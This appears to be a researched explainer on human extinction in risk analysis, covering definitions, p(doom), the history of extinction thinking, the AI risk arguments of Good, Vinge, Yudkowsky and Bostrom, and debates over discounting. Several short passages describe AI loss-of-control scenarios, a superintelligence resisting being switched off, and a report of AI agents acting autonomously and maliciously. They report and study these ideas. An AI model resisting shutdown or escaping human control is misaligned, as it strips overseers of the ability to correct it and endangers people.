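# Human extinction in risk analysis and in the public debate about AI

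## What does human extinction mean in risk analysis?

Human extinction is the death of all human beings. Risk analysts, who estimate how likely and how bad various harms would be, treat it as a category of its own because it has never happened and nobody would survive to recover or learn from it. Possible causes include natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, and man-made hazards, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. In recent years another man-made hazard, artificial intelligence, has brought the subject from specialist journals into ordinary politics.

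Writers on human extinction also use two broader terms, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". Much confusion comes from using these terms and "extinction" interchangeably.

### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people on a worldwide scale, with or without extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledge in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the term has no sharp definition. By their account, an earthquake that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage does not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage does, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the definition vague for disasters between those two levels. Other analysts prefer to define the threshold as a share of the population. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues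 (2016), in *Resetting the frame*, study an event that would kill 10% of humanity or do damage on a similar scale.

These thresholds are far apart. A tenth of the people now alive is more than 800 million, about eighty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic met the 10 million threshold but not the 10% one. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone, gives estimates of its death toll from 17.4 million to 100 million and puts the toll at 1 to 5% of the world's population. The Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearly one person in six, according to a HuffPost article on a 2016 report about such risks, so they would meet both thresholds. Readers therefore need to know which threshold a writer is using for "global catastrophe".

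A new disease that killed 10% of people would be a global catastrophe, but not human extinction. Although it would kill more people than both world wars combined, the survivors could rebuild.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic and permanent loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. The second part of the definition covers cases where people survive. For example, a war might destroy industry and most technical knowledge, leaving a few hundred million survivors who farm for as long as the species lasts and never rebuild what they lost. Bostrom calls this "unrecovered collapse". He also expects that a collapsed civilisation would probably rebuild eventually, so anyone who proposes this scenario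 needs to explain why recovery would not happen.

Only the death of everyone is human extinction. It is a global catastrophe too, and in nearly every case an existential one.

The exceptions come from the wording of Bostrom's definition. It includes the word "premature" because humanity must end at some point. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that if people lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, their eventual extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" because Bostrom sees no reason to call it a disaster if our descendants changed so much that biologists would class them as a new species. If AI systems killed every person and then built their own civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would have survived under a literal reading of that phrase.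 This would be human extinction, but whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the AI civilisation had any value.

### Why extinction is a high bar

Killing a very large number of people is much easier than killing all of them. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, a catastrophe that caused extinction would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and prevent humanity from understanding the threat and responding effectively.

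Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), turn these conditions into a simple formula. They picture three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover even if it does. The probability *p* that a given hazard causes extinction is then

*p = c × g × e*

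where *c* is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to finish everyone. If *c* and *g* are each 1 in 10 and *e* is 1 in 100, the result is 1 in 10,000. One strong layer is enough to make the product small, which is why so many frightening hazards turn out to be poor candidates for extinction.

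Much of the work on catastrophes concerns the first two factors. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024) argues that a severe global catastrophe needs a system people depend on to fail, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a breakdown in prevention. A large asteroid that nobody could deflect would meet all three conditions. Its impact would throw up dust that spread around the planet and blocked sunlight, so the food supply would fail and billions might die.

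Extinction still requires the last factor, *e*, and the variety of human circumstances is an obstacle to it. Some people spend months out of contact with everyone else, and some have several years of food stored. A hazard that kills directly must reach even submarine crews and isolated peoples. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see only a few ways this could happen. The hazard could be everywhere at once, like a burst of gamma rays or a toxin that fills the atmosphere. It could travel with people, like a virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill. Or some agent, human or machine, could seek out the survivors. They dismiss the possibility that a hazard would reach everyone by luck.

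A catastrophe could also end the species without directly killing everyone. Dust might block sunlight and prevent harvests for too many years, or a change in the environment might keep births below deaths. Such an extinction could take generations, and the last people might die of old age.

A population can lose most of its members without going extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Descendants of the survivors live there today.

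In ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, most familiar dangers fall short of this bar when they act alone. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction, and recent evidence has weakened the old idea that the Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out our ancestors. In one team's model, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine, though another team expects far less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges direct extinction unlikely from either an eruption or a nuclear war, and knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible path to extinction from a natural pandemic, since the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and then kill or sterilise almost all of them. On climate change, some experts find the direct risk of extinction very low, while others complain that researchers have hardly explored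 the worst cases.

A shorter list of hazards might cause extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out, would threaten extinction, although some scholars think a few populations would survive. A nearby stellar explosion could strip away the ozone layer. Among man-made hazards, the review treats extinction by engineered organisms as a remote possibility that can't be ruled out. The AI scenario it links most directly to extinction is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The concern is about systems with superhuman planning ability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites an international safety report from the same year that judged present systems incapable of causing loss of control, but it also describes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously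 and maliciously. ÓhÉigeartaigh suspects that the greatest direct risk may come from technologies nobody has yet developed.

Hazards can combine. For example, a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. ÓhÉigeartaigh takes such combinations seriously but still calls total extinction "a very high bar" for several threats at once.

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, tested the same intuition on AI. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, said in Scientific American that the team's starting hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers instead concluded that AI could cause extinction, though it would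 be extremely difficult, and that pandemics were a more dangerous route than nuclear war or climate change.

### Risk, and two meanings of probability

In ordinary speech a risk is a danger, but analysts usually mean something they can calculate. Baum (2009), reviewing Bostrom and Cirkovic's book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gives the general definition as probability multiplied by magnitude. To find an expected value, analysts multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance that all of 8 billion people die comes to 8,000. Counted in present lives, the two risks are about equal, although extinction is a thousand times less likely. Whether a count of present lives captures what would be bad about extinction is an ethical question.

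The magnitude of extinction is simple to state in lives: everyone. The probability is much harder, partly because the word has two meanings.

A frequency-based probability is based on how often an event has occurred in many comparable cases. If 1,000 out of 100,000 similar drivers crashed last year, an insurer can put the chance for the next such driver at about 1%. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact in much the same way. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that the record of craters and surveys of asteroids that pass harmlessly by constrain this estimate fairly tightly.

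A subjective probability is a number that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen. According to the HuffPost article, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "between one in three and even". He had no data on earlier missile crises, so his estimate was a judgement about that particular crisis.

The two meanings overlap. Suppose that no large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth this century. In one sense the risk is then zero, but nobody knows this until astronomers have traced every orbit, and in the meantime it makes sense to act as though there were a risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic compare this to a cave that may contain a lion. A person who cannot tell whether it does has good reason to stay out, even if the cave is empty. Probability in this sense describes someone's evidence, and past frequencies are an especially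 good kind of evidence.

For most man-made threats, that kind of evidence is missing. Analysts have no set of comparable planets where people built engineered pathogens or superhuman AI, so they cannot count how many survived. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that no rigorous scientific method can assign a probability even to a serious biological terrorist attack in the next decade. Analysts have to reason from analogies and plausible arguments, and the resulting estimates are subjective. Bostrom and Cirkovic defend the practice, arguing that studying only the risks that yield good statistics would mean ignoring many of the largest. This is a fair reason to make estimates, but it does not make any particular estimate accurate.

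In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines the relevant probability as roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence now available. Published estimates, however, are the beliefs of actual people, and two careful people can differ widely on the same evidence. They can't settle the disagreement with a bet either. Bostrom remarks in *Existential Risks* (2002) that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since the winner could never collect.

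### What p(doom) refers to

The best-known subjective probability in this field is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and online writers and spread to newspapers and podcasts from 2023. Axios quotes the view that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

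A p(doom) based on gut feeling can still be informative if listeners know what "doom" means, but they often do not, because speakers define it differently. Some mean that every human dies. Others include the death of most people, the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which AI systems permanently hold power over people, who may still live comfortably.

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk from AI at 20%. Anna counts only literal extinction. Ben counts any permanent loss of control, and he thinks AI systems that took over would probably leave people alive, so extinction accounts for only 2 of his 20 percentage points. Their estimates match, but Anna thinks extinction is ten times as likely as Ben does. If Anna adopted all of Ben's beliefs but kept her own definition, they would agree about what is likely to happen, yet she would report 2% and he would report 20%.

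Estimates of p(doom) are also hard to compare because they can cover different periods and assume different conditions. One speaker may mean "by 2100" and another "within ten years". Some give the chance of doom assuming that someone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. If a person puts that conditional chance at 40%, thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will build such a system, and assumes other kinds of AI pose no such danger, their overall figure is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Either number could appear in a headline as that person's p(doom).

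Formal research has the same problem. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a survey that asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". Respondents had to decide for themselves what was equivalently bad, so it is impossible to tell from their answers how much of the probability they assigned to extinction. The same review calls the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century similar to a 2008 survey's estimate of a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. But Ord's estimate covers any outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, including those in which billions of people are still alive.

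## How did human extinction become a subject of research?

People have told stories about the end of the world for thousands of years, but the older stories almost always leave somebody alive. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) recount the most widespread one, the story of the flood. An angry god sends the water, but one person gets a warning, builds a boat and later repopulates the earth. The Christian apocalypse also has survivors, in a sense, since the saved live for ever in heaven and the damned in hell. These endings had a meaning, usually punishment or justice, and people remained afterwards. Extinction as a natural event has no such meaning, and the universe would carry on with nobody left to draw a lesson from it.

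In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan describes at length how the idea of human extinction took hold. A timeline adapted from the book, *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, appeared the same year. The philosopher Émile Torres covers similar ground in *Human Extinction* (2024) and more briefly in the Salon article *We're all gonna die!* (2023).

Some ancient Greeks expected humanity to die out, but only temporarily. Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew that people had found marine fossils on dry land in Malta and Paros. He concluded that the Earth alternates between dry and wet ages, and that each wet age drowns all human life, after which people appear again. Torres calls this extinction in the weak sense, and uses the strong sense for extinction that is permanent. According to Moynihan, Plato and Lucretius also thought that anything that disappears from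 nature eventually returns. Christianity later made even temporary extinction hard to imagine, because Christians believed that each soul was immortal and that God's plan required people.

### Fossils and a cooling sun

Before about 1800, most naturalists did not believe that any species could go extinct, because they assumed that nature leaves no possibility permanently unused. Astronomy did little to change this at first. People who accepted that the Earth was one planet among many generally supposed that the others also had humanlike inhabitants, and so that the loss of one world would not matter much.

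The evidence against this view came from fossils. In the 1740s naturalists began to puzzle over reports of enormous bones from Siberia and America. The bones looked like an elephant's, so they might have come from elephants that had strayed, or from animals still living somewhere unexplored. In the 1790s the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that they came from different animals, mammoths and mastodons, which could hardly have escaped notice if they were still alive, given their size. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

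People could accept that mammoths had died out and still think humans were exempt from extinction. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, give Charles Darwin much of the credit for changing this view. His *On the Origin of Species* (1859) persuaded scientists that humans belong to the natural order. Four years later, William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley in Germany came from an extinct human species in our own genus.

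Novelists depicted human extinction before researchers studied it. In Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805), humanity dwindles through infertility. In Mary Shelley's novel of the same name (1826), a plague and other disasters kill everyone except the narrator. Moynihan considers Shelley's book the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe, because plants and animals live on after the people are gone.

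The first cause of human extinction that scientists widely accepted came from physics. The second law of thermodynamics, which physicists worked out in the early 1850s, implies that usable energy runs down, so the Sun would burn out and the Earth would freeze. Scientists of the time, who did not know about nuclear fusion, expected this within tens of millions of years. Extinction now seemed certain in the long run, however people behaved. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the hero travels 30 million years into the future and finds a cold, dark and nearly lifeless Earth.

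From the 1830s, scientists stopped explaining the Earth's past by worldwide catastrophes. For about 150 years, most believed that eruptions, floods and earthquakes did only local damage, so near-term human extinction from natural causes seemed unlikely. Opinion began to shift in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez argued that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. The identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 persuaded most doubters. Scientists therefore began to take near-term extinction from natural causes seriously only after people had begun to fear causing their own extinction.

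### Nuclear weapons and the Doomsday Clock

According to Torres, the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 led few people to think about extinction. People saw the atomic bomb as a more powerful weapon that might wreck civilisation but would leave survivors. That view changed with the hydrogen bomb, especially after a 1954 American test in the Marshall Islands, code-named Castle Bravo. The explosion released two and a half times as much energy as its designers expected and scattered radioactive particles as far as North America, India, Europe and Australia. This suggested that a war fought with many such bombs might poison everybody.

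That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell told a radio audience of about eight million that such a war would bring "universal death". The manifesto he issued with Albert Einstein and other scientists in 1955 was more cautious, saying that the best authorities thought a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the danger.

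Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in 1945. In 1947 it introduced the Doomsday Clock, a clock face on which midnight stands for global destruction. The hand began at seven minutes to midnight. It reached two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons, and was moved back to 17 minutes in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far.

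The Doomsday Clock's setting expresses the judgement of the *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board about how close people are to destroying their world with technologies of their own making. This excludes asteroids, and the destruction need not amount to extinction. The setting is not a probability or a forecast of when something will happen. The board uses no formula, so 85 seconds to midnight does not mean twelve times as much danger as 17 minutes. The clock reflects lasting conditions more than sudden crises, and it stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis.

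In the 1960s and 1970s, scientists were warning about other man-made dangers, including pesticides, overpopulation and the exhaustion of natural resources. In the early 1980s, some also warned of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight.

### Where Moynihan and Torres differ

The two historians agree about most of these events but disagree about which mattered. Moynihan puts the decisive change in the Enlightenment. Baron d'Holbach wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear with it irreversibly, and in 1778 Georges Buffon used experiments to estimate how long the planet would stay habitable. Moynihan thinks the essential step was learning to separate how nature is from how we want it to be. Torres puts the break in the nineteenth century, arguing that many people could take permanent extinction seriously only once religious belief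 had weakened among the educated, and that only the second law of thermodynamics gave them a sound scientific reason to expect it.

Moynihan and Torres also differ by half a century on when people began to fear that humanity could cause its own extinction. In Futures Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan dates this fear to around 1900 and says it grew after the First World War. His timeline also includes an earlier case from 1844, when the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an overcrowded, exhausted humanity blowing itself up. Torres says almost no one worried about near-term self-extinction before Castle Bravo.

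Much of this conflict arises because Moynihan and Torres are dating different things. Moynihan looks for the first people to state an idea, while Torres looks for the time when it became common and had good science behind it. Moynihan accepts that extinction became a policy issue only with nuclear weapons. Still, "almost no one" is too strong, because 19% of Americans in a 1950 Gallup poll, four years before Castle Bravo, said that another world war would mean an end to mankind.

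Moynihan counts the discovery of extinction among humanity's greatest achievements, because people can only take full responsibility for their future once they know they could lose it, whereas Torres describes a series of traumas. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, objects that Moynihan's version is too cheerful and omits the embarrassing role of British eugenicists. They wanted to control which people had children, and between the wars they wrote a great deal about extinction and collapse. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself. The word "eugenics" never appears in Moynihan's *X-Risk*. Harper warns that many of the eugenicists also had noble aims, though he does not accuse today's researchers of plotting anything similar and finds some of Torres's own attacks on them hyperbolic.

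### How machines joined the list

Beard and Torres identify "Darwin Amongst the Machines", published by the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, as the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. The argument that researchers still discuss comes from a 1965 essay, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker.

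Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

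Most of the later worry is about that condition, although Good himself was hopeful. His essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. But in a 1998 autobiographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the intelligence explosion its popular name. In a 1983 magazine essay, he predicted that creating intelligences greater than our own would bring history to "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In the sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) traces the warning of extinction from AI to this text. But in the passage Klainerman quotes, Vinge predicts a world beyond human understanding, not human extinction.

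Vinge was more explicit in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He disagreed with Good's treatment of the machine as a tool, arguing that it would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result, though perhaps not the most frightening.

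Neither writer explained in much detail why a superior machine would kill anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, did more to explain it. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about superhuman AI quickly. He then came to believe that such a system would be deadly unless its makers found a way to give it the right goals. In his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book, he argued that the system could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for the atoms in their bodies.

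Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in his 2002 paper on existential risks, with an example that echoes Yudkowsky's ideas. A superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom generalized the argument, claiming that high intelligence can serve almost any final goal and that most goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The book brought the argument to readers well beyond the small circle that had developed it.

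### A field with its own institutes

In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a book on the science and ethics of human extinction. He surveyed many threats together and defended the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer how long humanity will last from our place in the order of human births. Beard and Torres acknowledge Leslie as a founder but date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Most earlier writers had warned about one danger at a time, usually the one they knew best. Bostrom considered the dangers together and sorted them by outcome.

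He used four names for these outcomes. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into something greater than human. In a "shriek", greater-than-human beings do arise, but they achieve only a narrow part of what was possible. In a "whimper", they arise but gradually lose what we value. The field's founding paper was therefore about much more than extinction, since three of its four categories do not require anyone to be killed.

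The best-known estimate from these years came from Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, in *Our Final Century* (2003). He gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. Some later accounts wrongly report this as an even chance of human extinction, but Rees's estimate also covered a collapse that left a billion people alive. Beard and Torres see little scientific value in the figure but grant that it drew attention to the subject.

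Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Much of the institutes' money came from technology fortunes. By the end of 2021 the Oxford institute had received over 14 million dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It had also received money from Elon Musk.

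The Oxford institute closed in April 2024, while the Cambridge centre is still open. In its closing statement, the Oxford institute blamed growing administrative obstacles in the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

Beard and Torres divide the research into three waves. The first formed around Bostrom and drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Its members needed to know how to develop technologies such as AI and genetic engineering safely, because these might deliver the future they wanted but might also kill everyone. They mostly worked backwards from each possible disaster to its trigger and looked for ways to remove the trigger.

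After 2009 a second wave developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute, wrote this wave's most widely read book, *The Precipice* (2020), which gave his one-in-six estimate. Researchers in the third wave have closer ties to disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They pay less attention to single triggers and more to the global systems that make societies vulnerable, as Avin and colleagues do when they ask how a failure spreads.

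The waves overlap, and Beard and Torres point out that many scholars have worked in more than one. Torres is also a prominent critic of the first two, which may explain why the chapter calls the first one "techno-utopian", a label few of its members would have chosen.

### The dispute over values

In 2021 two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre, published a thorough criticism of it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the dominant approach mixes the study of how humanity might end with a particular set of moral beliefs, namely transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest sum of well-being and counts people who might exist as well as those who do. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far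 future.

They show how Bostrom's definition of an existential risk incorporates these beliefs. Under this definition, if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, their failure to reach technological maturity would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. The definition could affect policy. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction might welcome a permanent ban on a dangerous technology, while someone who follows Bostrom's definition might have to count the ban itself as a possible catastrophe.

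Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the beliefs behind the approach. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. They concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but object that researchers who speak for all humanity rely too heavily on one such view when nobody can be sure which moral theory is right. Alternatives have had little influence. By May 2021, Bostrom's two main papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to offer a different framework had 24.

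*Democratising Risk* proposes separating research on extinction from arguments about its ethics, bringing in people with other values and methods, and giving the public a say in what the field recommends. The 2024 version also stresses that the dominant approach suits the interests of elites who help to create the risks.

Defenders of the field can reply that people can oppose extinction without holding these moral beliefs. Ord, for example, also appeals to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp accept that such reasons count against extinction, but deny that they support strong longtermism. The two sides are therefore fairly close on extinction, but further apart on stalled progress and other futures in which people survive.

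The proposal for more democracy met stronger resistance. One effective altruist objected that public control of funding would rule out risky bets on neglected causes, and doubted that a citizens' assembly advised by a foundation's own researchers would spend the money very differently. The first objection has some historical support, since an assembly in 2002 would probably not have paid philosophers to study superintelligence. But it doesn't address who should decide what governments do with the research once it is funded.

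When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, mainly because they feared that criticising central figures would cost them their funding. She added that she did not know whether the fear was justified.

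## Is losing everyone far worse than losing almost everyone?

Most later writers discuss this question in the form that the philosopher Derek Parfit gave it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. The 99% war is worse than peace, and the 100% war is worse still. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He guessed that most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99% war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. Psychologists have since tested that guess. Parfit thought the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was "very much greater".

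His reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of this possible history took one day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. The survivors of a 99% war, about 80 million people at today's population, could rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that history. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham cites one estimate that a 100% war would be roughly a million times worse than a 99% war.

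Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of all the happiness that future people could have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness and value science, art and progress towards a just world. They would also object to extinction, because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. The second group matters because Parfit himself did not accept judging outcomes by total happiness. Doing so implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion.

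Both groups assume that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. If the survivors never did, an outcome Bostrom calls unrecovered collapse, humanity would lose much of the same future, and the 99% war would be nearly as bad as the 100% war.

### Multiplying by the future

Later writers turned Parfit's comparison into an expected-value argument. Suppose a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, or ten million billion. Now suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million. The expected gain is

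10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

or a hundred million, from a change in risk too small for anyone to notice. Bostrom uses sums of this kind to argue that even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

He also gives a much larger estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> lives, for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs most of its minds on computers. Even if this has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. A forum post titled *help me understand this expected value calculation* is about this arithmetic, which is wrong. The inputs multiply to 10<sup>30</sup> lives, while Bostrom's answer is 10<sup>20</sup>, which is ten billion times smaller. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because with a future this large almost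 any figures would favour prevention.

Jason Matheny applied the same reasoning to asteroids in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). According to the Lifeboat Foundation, which had him on its scientific advisory board, he found that a defence against them would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a $20 billion defence system halves a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid kills everyone this century. If 10 billion people would otherwise be alive on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years, the system saves an average of 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 each.

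Such calculations can also lead to absurd budgets. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports one that assumes humanity has another 50 million years and 3 quadrillion more people ahead of it. At $50,000 per life, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, and it would make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid strike, more than nine times the size of the world economy. Rendall notes that the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion in 2004, which would cover only 12 billion people at $50,000 per life. The two costs differ by a factor of 250,000, depending on how much of the future is counted.

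### Discounting and fat tails

Economists usually reduce the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 5% as much as the same benefit today, and benefits in the distant future count for almost nothing.

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, rejected the idea that people matter less because they live later. Apart from an adjustment for future people being richer, it discounted the future only because humanity might go extinct. It assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which compounds to about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>).

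The Review assumed this rate, which kept the sums finite, and did not derive it from evidence about extinction. If the rate stayed constant, humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. An economist who thought the risk might eventually fall close to zero would give the distant future far more weight.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that catastrophes could matter more than the choice of discount rate. His argument depends on fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The expected loss under such a distribution can be finite or infinite. If a loss ten times as large is always a hundredth as likely, each tenfold step up in size adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total is finite. If a loss ten times as large is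 always half as likely, each step adds five times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how an infinite result can arise even when the underlying hazard follows a thin-tailed bell curve. Nobody has observed catastrophic warming, so analysts must estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data, and uncertainty about that spread fattens the tail. Each further fall in consumption also hurts people more than the last, because it brings them closer to starvation. Weitzman's result, which he named the dismal theorem, is that under his assumptions the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks as outcomes worsen, so there is no limit to what society should give up today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

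His example was global warming. He put the chance of warming above 10°C within about two centuries at roughly 5%, and above 20°C at 1%, if governments tightened their policies only gradually. He admitted that these were "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

An obvious way to remove the infinity is to cap the loss, since the dead cannot lose any more. Weitzman does this by tying the worst possible loss to a value for the survival of civilisation. The answer is then finite, but it grows without limit as that value rises, and nobody knows how to set the value.

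William Nordhaus, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he tested one of these conditions with a simplified model. In that model, the result is infinite only if a standard measure of people's risk aversion is at least one more than a number that describes how quickly the tail thins. He estimated that number from economic slumps, including data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and got about 2.3 to 4.5. If it is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4. Nordhaus thinks people are normally less cautious than that, and Weitzman himself considers 2 plausible.

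These data are better evidence about depressions than about extinction, because every country in the sample had a functioning world around it and no slump came close to killing everyone.

Weitzman had already answered the first version of the critique. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) points out that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the type of utility function he was criticising. If that function gives unreliable answers about extremes, then Nordhaus's recommendation of gradual cuts in emissions is also in doubt. Their views ended up fairly close. Weitzman later described the infinite limit as empirically unbelievable, and Nordhaus accepted that extreme events sometimes matter more than anything else in a decision.

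Nordhaus also pointed out that the dismal theorem describes how bad the prospects are but includes no policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect spending on prevention, however much harm they would do. In all these sums, the value of prevention depends on how much a particular action would change the prospects.

### Why the future has to become safer

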